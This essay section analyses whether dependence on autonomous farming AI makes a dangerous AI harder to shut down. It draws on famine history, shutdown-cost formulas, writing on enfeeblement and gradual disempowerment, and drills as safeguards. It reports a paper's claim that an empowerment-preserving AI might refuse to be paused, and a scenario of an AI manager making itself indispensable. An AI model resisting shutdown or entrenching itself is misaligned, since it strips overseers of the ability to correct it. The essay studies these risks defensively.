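North Korea lost more of its energy supply than Cuba did, and it had only one main growing season a year. Cubans can plant something in almost any month, so they can replace a failed crop sooner.

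Politics probably mattered at least as much. Cuba kept a rationing system that reached nearly everyone. It broke up most of its state farms in 1993 and reopened farmers' markets in 1994, which gave people a reason to grow more. North Korea's government prioritized the army and the capital and largely stopped sending food to the north-east. It restricted travel and private trade, and did not ask for large-scale foreign aid until 1995. It also cut the grain that farm families could keep, and many hid part of the crop in response. Neither country was a democracy, so democracy alone can't explain the difference.

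Cuba also had more to sell than North Korea. It could attract tourists and foreign investors despite the American embargo, while North Korea had defaulted on its debts and had few exports that other countries wanted. Once food aid arrived, it fed a substantial part of the North Korean population, but in a worldwide stoppage no other country would have food to spare.

Surviving skills help to explain how Cuba brought back its oxen, but they did not prevent famine in North Korea. About a third of North Koreans lived on farms and knew how to plant and weed rice by hand. They starved because their skill could not replace fertiliser on poor soil or make the government share the harvest.

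A country with autonomous farms would have the opposite problem if its AI failed. It might have plenty of diesel, fertiliser and electricity, but few people who knew how to use them. Cuba could still find ox drivers after about thirty years of mechanisation, but a country that had used driverless tractors for fifty years might find almost nobody who remembered driving a tractor.

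## Does dependence on AI make a dangerous AI harder to switch off?

Dependence on an AI for food makes the AI harder to switch off, mainly because a shutdown could starve the people who order it. How much harder depends on whether they have another way to produce food and whether the dangerous AI is the one running the farms. Nobody has faced this choice yet, so the evidence consists of arguments and simple models.

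### Kaczynski's argument

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the argument famous in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had read it in an early copy of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

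Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, though nobody surrenders to the machines and the machines don't seize power. Eventually, the decisions needed to run society become too complex for people to make intelligently, and people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

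A society could let machines make nearly every decision and still keep a manual fallback, much as airlines keep pilots, and Kaczynski doesn't explain why it wouldn't. In farming, one reason is that a fallback can cost a farm more than it is worth to that farm, even when it is well worth the money to society.

Joy discussed these worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that humans would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes. Hillis seemed at peace with the idea. In Kaczynski's argument, though, people become dependent by getting used to each change.

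### When a shutdown is worth it

The argument has a simple form. Let q be the chance that an AI is dangerous, L the loss it would cause if people left it running, and D the cost of shutting it down. A shutdown is worthwhile when

q × L > D, or q > D/L

Suppose L is 100. If people can easily manage without the AI, D might be 1, and they should shut it down if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1%. If they need it to eat, D might be 50, and that threshold rises to 50%.

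A sensible government could therefore leave on an AI that it thought was 40% likely to be dangerous, because it would be accepting an average loss of 40 to avoid a certain loss of 50. With a good fallback, it could have shut the AI down at a loss of 1, so dependence has made the country worse off by 39, even if food production never stops.

Harvests give a rough idea of how D might change. In the earlier examples of an AI failure, a country whose tractors still had seats lost 14% of its harvest, while one whose machines mostly had no controls for a driver lost 55%. If the cost of a shutdown were proportional to the lost food, the threshold would be about four times as high in the second country. The real gap would probably be wider, because feeding less grain to animals could cover a 14% loss fairly easily. (Both losses are guesses.)

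A shutdown would do the most damage just before planting. A government that received a warning in April might therefore wait until after the harvest, which would leave a dangerous AI running for another six months.

There are at least three complications:

- Dependence raises L too. An AI that runs farms can do more harm than one that only advises them, and its mistakes do more damage as people become less able to cope, even if the AI itself never changes. If D rose from 1 to 50 while L doubled to 200, the threshold would be 25% rather than 50%.
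- If the danger is human extinction, L may be thousands of times larger than the cost of even a terrible famine. Someone who accepts that should shut the AI down at quite a low q, however dependent people are. But a government would be comparing a disputed forecast with a famine that it was certain to cause, and voters would know whom to blame.
- D is the cost of switching off the particular AI that is dangerous. If tractors run on small models of their own, people can shut down a dangerous general-purpose AI without losing a harvest. They lose that option if farm machines, seed suppliers and lorry companies all come to rely on the same general-purpose model.

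The formula also holds only if a shutdown is certain to work. If it works with probability s, the threshold becomes D/(s × L). With D at 50 and s at one half, the threshold reaches 100%, so a shutdown is never worth trying. In a country with a good fallback, where D is 1, the same s raises the threshold only from 1% to 2%, so a shutdown can be worth trying even if it may fail.

### What a shutdown takes

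In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki list six factors that affect people's ability to intervene:

- whether they can find the process that is causing harm
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone has effective authority to stop it
- whether they can isolate or interrupt its parts
- how far important functions depend on it
- whether they have an independent fallback

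Sienicki and Sienicki give these factors no weights and no formula, so the list works better as a checklist than as a measure. Dependence and the fallback mostly determine how much harm a shutdown does, while the other factors mostly determine whether it succeeds.

A fallback has to be independent of the failure it is meant to cover. A second copy of a farm AI in another data centre would keep tractors running through a power cut at the first. If the AI itself were the danger, the second copy would be no use and could make matters worse, because people would have to find and stop both. Tractors that each carry their own copy of the model would cope better with the loss of a server, but they would be even harder to stop. Tractors that people can drive manually would help both in a power cut and if the AI were dangerous.

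People don't always have to understand a problem before they intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits or precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning sign. That is reasonable for a chatbot, where a false alarm wastes an afternoon, but it would be reckless for a food supply with no fallback, where a false alarm during planting could ruin a harvest. Dependence therefore rules out some of the fastest safeguards and makes people slower to use the others.

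### Enfeeblement

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that competition between companies leads to enfeeblement. A company that keeps its human workers loses to one that replaces them with AI, as a clothing maker with hand looms would lose to one with industrial looms. They say AI also makes society faster and more complicated, until the only practical way to manage it is to use more AI. People then have little reason to learn anything difficult, and they forget how their civilisation works.

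Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a kind of natural selection. Many people would refuse to give up an AI that had become part of a power grid, because power would be less reliable without it. Such an AI will tend to outlast one that people can easily remove, whether or not it has any drive to survive. The same could happen on farms. Suppose one AI manager keeps its farm's old tractors in working order, while another sells its farm's tractors to cut costs. The second farm makes more money at first, and after a few years it cannot do without its AI manager.

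Lost skills could also make the danger harder to see. People who rely on AI for complex tasks may lose the ability to recognise when its advice is inappropriate, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. That would make them less able to find evidence of danger, even though their dependence means they would need stronger evidence to justify a shutdown.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more concerned with how knowledge passes from one generation to the next. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilisation has continued only because each generation taught the next, which has taken roughly a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. If machines can run everything, people lose the practical reason for that effort. They could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse,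 2026).

Russell's remedy is a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability. Rousse calls this a helpful start but thinks Russell misidentifies what people are most at risk of losing. For Rousse, it is the capacity to care about things, which he treats as a set of skills that need practice. One of these skills is committing to a project without a guarantee of success. It matters for farming because a manual fallback needs people who will keep practising a job they may never have to do.

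These writers mostly treat the loss of skill as a cause of dependence. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues instead that AI first becomes so good that relying on human decisions no longer makes sense, and people lose their skills afterwards. If he is right, a fall in farmers' skills would be a late warning, because by then nobody would have a good reason to hand the work back to them.

### The production web

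People could also keep all their skills and still lose the ability to switch off an AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several versions of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages staff and finds profitable deals. Those that automate fastest do best, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they form a "production web", which can mine, build and manufacture without people. Goods become very cheap, and regulators can no longer follow how the companies make them.

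In one version, some people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies. That would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so the governments do nothing. In a faster version, automated organisations build free houses and robotic farms within a year. The farms feed a large share of humanity for free, which makes it hard for worried officials to object. Both versions end with the companies using up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

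Critch's main point is that stopping one company or fixing one AI would not change the outcome, because competition would push another into the same role. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI safer.

The stories show how this could happen, but not that it is likely. Farmland and water usually run down over years, and governments have often protected them once harvests or wells began to fail. In Critch's story, countries also loosen their rules because those with strict rules fall behind economically. But a country with millions of small farmers could fall behind and still feed itself, so a shutdown would harm it much less, but it might not have the power to impose a shutdown on other countries.

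### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that large institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people in this way, and people lose much of their influence. The loss in one area can then spread to others, for example when automated companies use their wealth to influence the government.

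Kulveit and colleagues distinguish an absolute loss, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from one in which people might become richer while they control a shrinking share of society. Food matters most in the absolute case. An economy built around AI might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Even if nobody shut down the farms, data centres and factories could outbid them for land, water and electricity, making food too expensive for people who no longer earned anything.

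North Korea's famine gives this mechanism some support, since the government put the army and the capital, whose loyalty it needed, ahead of the north-east. The case involved human rulers rather than AI, so it shows only that a state may neglect people it doesn't need.

Teaching people to farm would protect much less against gradual disempowerment than against enfeeblement. Someone may know how to grow wheat but have no land and no way to get any. Still, people who can feed themselves can more easily refuse an institution's demands, so a fallback would also help somewhat against disempowerment.

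### Attempts to measure it

Most of these accounts are hard to test, and researchers have only recently begun to measure parts of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with an AI assistant for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The paper doesn't treat deferring to an AI as a problem in itself, which seems right, since a farmer who follows good advice may be getting what he wants. It also distinguishes these cases from the more permanent and structural loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues, so the low rate is little reassurance that people will keep control of food production.

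*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal index for one person with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can expect to achieve now

Suppose, using invented figures, that a farmer could have harvested eight tonnes a hectare by himself and now harvests nine with the AI's advice. By this index he has gained. But the paper also models what a person could still secure while ignoring the adviser, and under its assumptions this falls as the adviser's influence grows. After ten years, the farmer might manage only five tonnes alone. If he still harvested nine with the advice, the index would still show a gain, but switching off the adviser would lose him four tonnes a hectare instead of one.

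*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how long governments might have before the loss becomes irreversible. It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, and uses a separate rate of 9% for unused skills. At 8%, capacity would halve in about eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%, for which halving would take between about four and 23 years. The 8% comes from studies of outsourcing and of individuals who rely on AI, so it is little more than a guess for a government, let alone for a farm system.

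### If the AI is on people's side

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, lists several reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. One is that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced AI will help them solve this one. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people would want, could run the farms well and hand them back on request. It could also train farmers and maintain old tractors at very little cost.

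This is a good objection if people can be sure the AI is aligned. In the shutdown formula, q would then be close to zero, and a high D would hardly matter except in an accidental stoppage. But people keep a fallback in case they are wrong about the AI, and they can't find out whether they are wrong by assuming it is aligned.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that each AI could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people need. A farm AI might maximise a company's profit, and a lending AI might favour the most profitable farms. Both would be doing as instructed, yet together they could close every farm that a person knew how to run.

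Even an AI designed to protect human power might resist being shut down. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI should increase people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and distribute that ability fairly among them. Such an AI might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it, according to the paper. Refusing would make sense under that objective in a country with no other way to produce food, because pausing the AI would leave people hungry and much less able to do anything else.

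A better model might be a good parent, who doesn't do a child's homework. Rousse describes an essay in which the writer Brian Christian suggests that a real carer sometimes overrides what people want in the moment for their long-term good. An AI like that would insist that farmers plant a few fields themselves each spring. But farmers might well switch to an AI that didn't, at least while they still had a choice.

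### Reliance on specialists

Dependence is also nothing new. City dwellers have relied on farmers for thousands of years, and few people can make their own shoes or medicine. This dependence has mostly gone well and has made nearly everyone richer.

Human specialists can cut off supplies too. In September 2000, British farmers and lorry drivers blockaded oil refineries to protest against fuel tax, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry within days. The protesters went home after about a week. They lived in the country they were disrupting and needed its shops, hospitals and the goodwill of their neighbours. An AI would have fewer such ties, and its behaviour would depend much more on its training and on whoever controlled it.

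Human specialists also keep a skill within human society. If a country fell out with its farmers, it could in principle train new ones, and some of the old ones would help. But people may have nobody else to learn from if the only specialist is an AI. The comparison with ordinary specialists is therefore reassuring about autonomous farming only while a reasonable number of people still farm.

### Owners and voters

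People will presumably still own the farms and elect governments, so they could order a change if things went badly. 80,000 Hours describes how owners might stop using that power. In its scenario, a company's board overrules its AI, the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy, and the board learns not to do it again. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital would not be enough to keep people in power. An owner who doesn't understand the business can dismiss the AI that runs it, but would probably need another AI to choose the replacement.

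Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more basic criticism of gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out how people notice what is happening, organise and fight back, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People could slow or reverse the process, perhaps before the most capable AI arrives.

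Farming offers some support for Jedlička. American farmers complained about locked tractors for years, and Deere has now agreed to share its repair tools. Farmers in the European Union grow hardly any genetically modified crops, largely because the public objected to them and they were easy to do without. But the EU still imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soybeans for animal feed, because it depends on them and would struggle to replace them.

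Resistance is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the slide into dependence is inevitable, but it probably works best early. Voters might shut down farm AI after one bad scandal if doing so made bread only slightly more expensive. If it meant losing half the harvest, they would be more likely to vote against anyone who suggested it.

### Switching to a rival

Smith worried about farm software, but he also said people could use a rival AI to fix a faulty one. A rival could also make shutting down the faulty AI much less disruptive, because it would take over running the farms.

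How much this helps depends on whether both AIs have the same fault. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems built on shared models can make the same errors. Let S be the cost of switching, and let r be the chance that the rival is dangerous if the first AI is. Leaving aside the chance that only the rival is dangerous, switching is worthwhile when

q > S / ((1 − r) × L)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that S is 5 and L is 100. The threshold is then 5% if the two are unrelated and 25% if r is 0.8, both well below the 50% that applied when the only alternative was to lose the harvest. So having a rival lowers the threshold a good deal even if the rival is fairly similar, but not if it is a copy.

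The switch to a rival AI would also have to be quick, but replacing the AI in driverless machines could take months. A country that had never tried the rival on its own machines might therefore suffer the full effects of a shutdown for at least one season. If Critch is right that competition between AI companies pushes people out of production, a rival could replace one bad AI but would be under the same pressure to run farms without people.

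## Would the loss be permanent, and how likely is it?

A worldwide stoppage could cause the worst famine in history. Society would probably recover eventually, and human extinction is very unlikely, because many people around the world can still grow food without the machines. Permanent disempowerment is harder to rule out, since an AI or a government that controlled the food supply could stop people from taking it back.

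### What would make it permanent

A famine can kill millions of people without ending a society. China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 15 and 45 million, yet the government stayed in power and the population soon grew again. In a collapse, government, trade and industry would stop working across most of the world for a long time.

Even a very long collapse may not be permanent. The city of Rome declined dramatically in the fifth century and didn't pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's work on collapse. Someone in 1400 could have wrongly concluded, after nine centuries without a recovery, that the decline was permanent. The island of Ireland still has fewer people than before the potato famine of the 1840s, but nobody would call it a collapsed society.

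*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats "no recovery by a certain date" and "no recovery ever" as separate claims. The second claim requires a mechanism that removes every realistic way to recover. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough to support it, because the estimate may only reflect how little anyone knows. Regaining enough capacity for a viable future would count as recovery, even if people never recreated today's world.

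If automated farming stopped, people could learn from books and from farmers who never automated, convert the machines, or build simpler ones. The loss would be permanent only if something blocked all of these routes, everywhere, for good.

### Who would survive

Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, the last two with wrecked infrastructure and a colder climate. She judged extinction exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than survival only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

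Part of her reasoning is that scattered groups would have to die out separately. If each of n groups independently has a chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. The table applies this formula to eight million survivors, with a 99% chance that any given group dies out.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
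| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows require a 99% chance that practically nobody in a group of 100,000 or a million survives, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

Independence between the groups matters more, as it did for backup guidance systems on a farm. If there were also a 5% chance of something that killed every group, the figure in the first row would rise from 0.03% to about 5%. Rodriguez's reassurance applies much better to an AI that has stopped working than to a hostile one that is still running, which might hunt down hand farmers in Malawi.

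She estimates there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, and expects at least a tenth of those alive after a catastrophe to have the skills and supplies to carry on. Other survivors would have a "grace period" to learn while they lived on leftover food and goods. To see whether books could teach these survivors, she looked at European explorers who had starved in places where local people ate well. She searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers and found nearly all of it.

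Finding a technique in a handbook is much easier than using it while hungry, especially when part of the skill is tacit. People would also have less time to learn after a farm stoppage than in most of her cases, because nobody would have died yet and leftover supplies would have to feed everyone. She calculates that these supplies could support billions of people for only several months to a year, but a much smaller population for up to a decade or more.

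Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she spent only five to ten hours on the section about surviving without modern food, water and power. But her conclusion about extinction can hold despite large errors. She cites an estimate that subsistence farming could support as many as three billion people. That is far fewer than Cole and colleagues calculated for farming without industry, and it would mean billions of deaths, but it is still more than 30,000 times the upper end of her range of 8,000 to 80,000.

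### How long rebuilding might take

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) starts from a much smaller number of survivors, assuming that a hundred people living close together could be enough to save humanity. They might have to begin by hunting and gathering. Once they could farm and share ideas as early farmers did, he expects their descendants to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Early farming populations doubled about every thousand years, and twenty doublings would turn 7,000 people into seven billion.

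Hanson thinks libraries and machines would be of little use to the survivors, because a tool is valuable only alongside other tools, skills and customers. A hundred people can't support an industrial society, however many manuals they own. MacAskill is more hopeful about surviving tools and knowledge, but he considers the death of 99% of humanity, which would leave 80 million people. Both could be right, because 80 million people would include mechanics, chemists and many farmers. A failure of farm AI would probably leave many more survivors than that. MacAskill guesses that recovery could take centuries.

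Past recoveries from disaster are somewhat encouraging, but they differ from a farm stoppage in important ways. A Happier World notes that Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, and Europe within two centuries of the Black Death. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. The Black Death killed farmers but left the survivors with the same skills and ploughs and more land each, whereas a stoppage would leave plenty of people without their way of farming.

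Newer research uses larger sets of cases. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to follow prehistoric populations over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted a few centuries, and the longest about 2,000 years. Populations that had suffered more downturns recovered faster from the next one, so a society whose machines have rarely failed might recover more slowly. Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer (2024) studied 23 regional histories and found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from simple farming communities into complex states. People rebuilding after a collapse might do it faster because, unlike those early farmers, they would have books about complex societies.

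In a 2020 draft that she later published with warnings about its accuracy, Rodriguez guessed that survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster than people did the first time. By that guess, it would take them 100–3,700 years if the original Industrial Revolution happened about when it should have been expected, and 1,000–33,000 years if it was a lucky accident.

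The range of 3 to 90 comes from multiplying five guesses:

- natural resources and leftover goods: 0.5 to 1.5
- surviving knowledge: 1.1 to 2
- population growth: 1.1 to 3
- institutions and values: 5 to 10
- possible hostility to technology: 0.9 to 1

Most of the speed-up depends on the fourth guess, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the speed-up factor would range from about 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding could take longer than the original development did. When she published the draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time.

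### What could get in the way

Fuel is the most familiar worry. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation, has asked whether people could rebuild without fossil fuels. Lall (2015) reports Dartnell's point that people have already used the oil that was easiest to drain, in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*. Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* quotes his warning that it's easy to underestimate how much people depend on these fuels. Industry needs them for transport and for the very hot furnaces that make steel, bricks and cement. MacAskill has a similar worry about coal near the surface.

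Charcoal can replace coal in some furnaces, and Brazil makes part of its iron with charcoal from tree plantations. But trees need land, and hungry people would want that land for crops. Hanson thinks used-up resources would matter little, because growth rates don't seem to depend much on resources. His evidence comes from societies that could usually trade for what they lacked, so it may not apply to a world that has to start again. In the worst case, expensive energy would keep growth so slow that every gain in food would go to feeding a larger population, and nobody would ever be free to build factories. But people would inherit enormous amounts of refined metal, and after a failure of AI alone they would still have working mines and wells.

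Problems with seed and soil are more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent one. Many farms buy hybrid seed and would have to find varieties that breed true, but seed banks and small farmers still keep them. Evan Thaler and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about a third of the cropland in the American Corn Belt had lost its richest layer of soil, and that this cut yields by about 6%. Fertiliser makes up for some of the damage, so yields would fall further without it. Phosphorus would be the hardest nutrient to replace, although people can get small amounts from crushed bones.

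Conflict could do more harm than either. Rodriguez notes that people usually cooperate after a disaster, but they usually expect help to arrive. She expects that without that hope, armed groups would fight over food until few enough people remain to live on what is left. She doesn't think they would fight to extinction, but she spent only an hour or two on the question. Hanson explains how cooperation might break down. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to save his life. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop planting crops that someone might steal.

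There might also be too few teachers. People could see from old machines and buildings what was possible, but not how to do it. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation notes that later peoples lived among the ruins of great empires, but that aqueducts "are worthless without a society around them". Europeans could visit Rome's Pantheon for more than a thousand years, but in that time they built no other concrete dome to match it. Teachers would be scarcest for complicated machines, while hundreds of millions of people could still teach others to use a hoe.

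None of these obstacles, even in combination, would clearly make the loss permanent. Each makes recovery slower or less likely, but people could work around it given enough centuries. An AI or a ruler that kept blocking recovery could more plausibly make the loss permanent. If a government held the only working farm machines during a famine, it could decide who ate, and might keep that power long after the famine ended. In a comment on the script from A Happier World, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), calls both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely but not impossible. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since these could be much worse than today's.

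### Doubts about the whole scenario

Automation may never spread widely enough for everyone to depend on it. Small farms grow roughly a third of the world's food, mostly without autonomous machines, which is a very good reason to doubt that humans would go extinct. It is a weaker reason to doubt famine, since some countries with many small farmers, such as Egypt, also import a lot of grain. Robots may become cheap enough for small farms within a few decades, and this protection would then gradually disappear.

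To cause a worldwide collapse, a stoppage would also have to last much longer than repairs usually take. Most stoppages so far have ended within three weeks, and the world typically stores at least four months of food. Harvests are also spread across the year. A six-week stoppage in April and May would disrupt the planting of American corn and Australian wheat, but most of the northern hemisphere's wheat would already be in the ground, and Argentina would not plant most of its crops until later.

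The main reply is that repair times might not stay short. If AI systems also did the repairs, one fault could disable both the farms and whatever normally fixes them, as happens in Forster's story. In *Systemic Existential Risk*, Manheim goes further and suggests that a certain type of complexity may inevitably make societies fragile. If so, engineers could fix every known fault and still face a growing risk from combinations of faults. Complexity doesn't always make things more fragile, though, since airliners have become both far more complex and far safer since the 1960s. But a world that relied on one food system might not survive its first accident, so it might never get the chance to learn from thousands of them, as airlines did.

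AI could also teach people the skills they had lost. Some models already run on a laptop without an internet connection, and one that can analyze a photograph of a sick plant would be much better than a handbook. AI might also help engineers write new control software for the tractors. This objection greatly weakens the scenario if one company's farm AI fails and others still work. It matters less if the power is off, or if people shut the AI down because they no longer trust any of it. Even excellent teaching couldn't supply tractors with steering wheels or make up for a missed planting season.

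The most important doubt may be that automation could prevent more hunger than it risks. The UN estimated that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024, and cheaper food would help many of them. Suppose that automated farming saved 100,000 lives a year, and that a stoppage without a fallback would kill a billion people. Automation would then save more lives than it cost, on average, as long as the chance of such a stoppage was below 1 in 10,000 a year. (All three numbers are invented.)

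The benefit could be smaller than this suggests, because war and poverty cause much of today's hunger and the farms automating fastest are in rich countries. A country could also use the machines and still pay for a fallback, which would keep most of the benefit. The objection is therefore a good argument against banning autonomous farming, but not against preparing for its failure.

### How likely it is

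Most writers on this scenario describe its likelihood only in words. Turchin and Denkenberger, for example, call their version a low-probability event. Some broader risks have numerical estimates, but these vary enormously.

Hanson extended the statistics of past wars to events large enough to kill everyone. His model gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year if people hardly differ in their ability to survive, and about a 1 in 500,000 chance that fewer than a hundred people survive if they differ a lot. He presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. The 500-fold gap shows how much humanity's survival could depend on some people living differently from the rest, as farmers with hand tools do now.

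In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% among experts and 2.1% among forecasters with good track records. For AI causing extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Dividing these medians suggests, very roughly, that the experts expected a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and the forecasters about a fifth. Both groups were much more pessimistic than Rodriguez, perhaps because they were imagining an AI that keeps attacking. The survey and the tournament cover every way AI could cause such harm, so the chance for food alone should be lower. They also predate several years of rapid AI progress.

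The table gives a low and a high guess for how likely each step in the sudden version of the food scenario is this century, given that the earlier steps have happened. The guesses are invented, but most informed people's views would probably fall between them.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major grain exporters hand food production to machines | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Too few people keep the skills to take over | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
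| The machines stop widely for months | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| People fail to take over, and society collapses | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Society never recovers | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives a chance of collapse between about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 5. Including the fifth step gives a chance of permanent collapse between about 1 in 11 million and 1 in 26. Few people would choose the lowest guess at every step, or the highest, so most overall estimates should fall well inside these ranges.

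The fifth step is the most uncertain, followed by the third. Better evidence on how quickly farmers lose their skills would help, but knowing how often long stoppages happen would narrow the overall estimate much more. Evidence about the third step will accumulate as more farms automate, but nobody can observe the fifth without living through a collapse.

These figures leave out the slow version, in which the machines never stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts such cases separately:

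chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance that it is permanent) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 1% chance of being permanent, the risk of a permanent catastrophe would be 0.1%. A 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe would be five times as large. These numbers are invented, but they show that gradual disempowerment could account for most of the permanent risk even if a sudden famine is more likely.

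## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what is known about them?

Most proposed safeguards would cost far less than a lost harvest, but nobody has tested them against a failure of autonomous farming. The best evidence comes from pilots and sailors who practise without their machines, and from countries that store grain. No AI or infrastructure law in the EU, UK or US appears to require farms to keep a manual fallback.

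### Practice without the machines

The most direct way to keep a skill is to make people use it. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. This advice isn't binding, but pilots must perform some manoeuvres by hand in training, such as recovering from a stall.

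Two of the FAA's warnings apply well to farming. The FAA says pilots know the compulsory exercises so well that their performance may not show how skilled they are, so trainers should add surprises. It also says airlines should avoid quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. Nobody has that evidence for farming either, so a rule that every farmer must plant 20 acres by hand each spring would be a guess.

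European regulators are more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) reports that some European airlines require automation for everything except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible. Farmers can practise manual work more freely because planting a crooked row of corn doesn't endanger anyone.

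The US Navy has tried to restore a skill it stopped teaching, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars with a sextant. Its officer training corps dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006, according to gCaptain, which also describes how merchant marine cadets helped the Navy relearn it. The Academy brought the subject back in 2015 because satellite navigation can fail or an enemy can jam it. At first the Academy offered only a three-hour introduction, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

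Since 2015, Navy rules have also required ships to practise celestial navigation every day. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's navigator course whether they had ever done the exercise, and fewer than half had (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025, *Ships must practice celestial navigation*). Most admitted it was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up. A farmer would be under at least as much pressure to skip a drill during planting.

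Serious practice can still work as a safeguard. In February 2022 the USS *Essex* sailed 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California in five days with all electronic navigation on the bridge switched off. The ship was five miles off its track after the first day and stayed within two miles after that. The crew had prepared on two earlier ocean crossings by comparing the positions they worked out from the stars with GPS. During the voyage, a team in another room monitored GPS and would have raised the alarm if the ship had strayed by more than ten miles.

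The voyage took a lot of expert time. O'Donnell, who teaches the subject, and Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. They also wrote the account of the voyage themselves. One well-prepared ship is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet. The Navy has since lengthened its navigator course from five weeks to seven and ordered ships to practise on every open-ocean crossing, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*.

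### Drills, reserves and apprentices

A farm could copy the *Essex* by planting one field by hand while the driverless system recorded mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a farm with 2,000 acres of corn did this on 40 acres and lost 5% of the yield there. At $800 an acre, the lost corn would be worth $1,600, and the drill would also take a day or two of the farmer's time. A good drill would include a fault for the farmer to find, because pilots' mental skills faded more than their manual control.

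Governments would probably have to pay farms to keep a fallback for when automation fails, since it is often worth more to society than to the farm. The US government already covers around 60% of farmers' crop insurance premiums, and could cover a slightly larger share for farms that pass a drill in working without automation. That would give farmers a reason to do the drill properly, as long as someone observed it.

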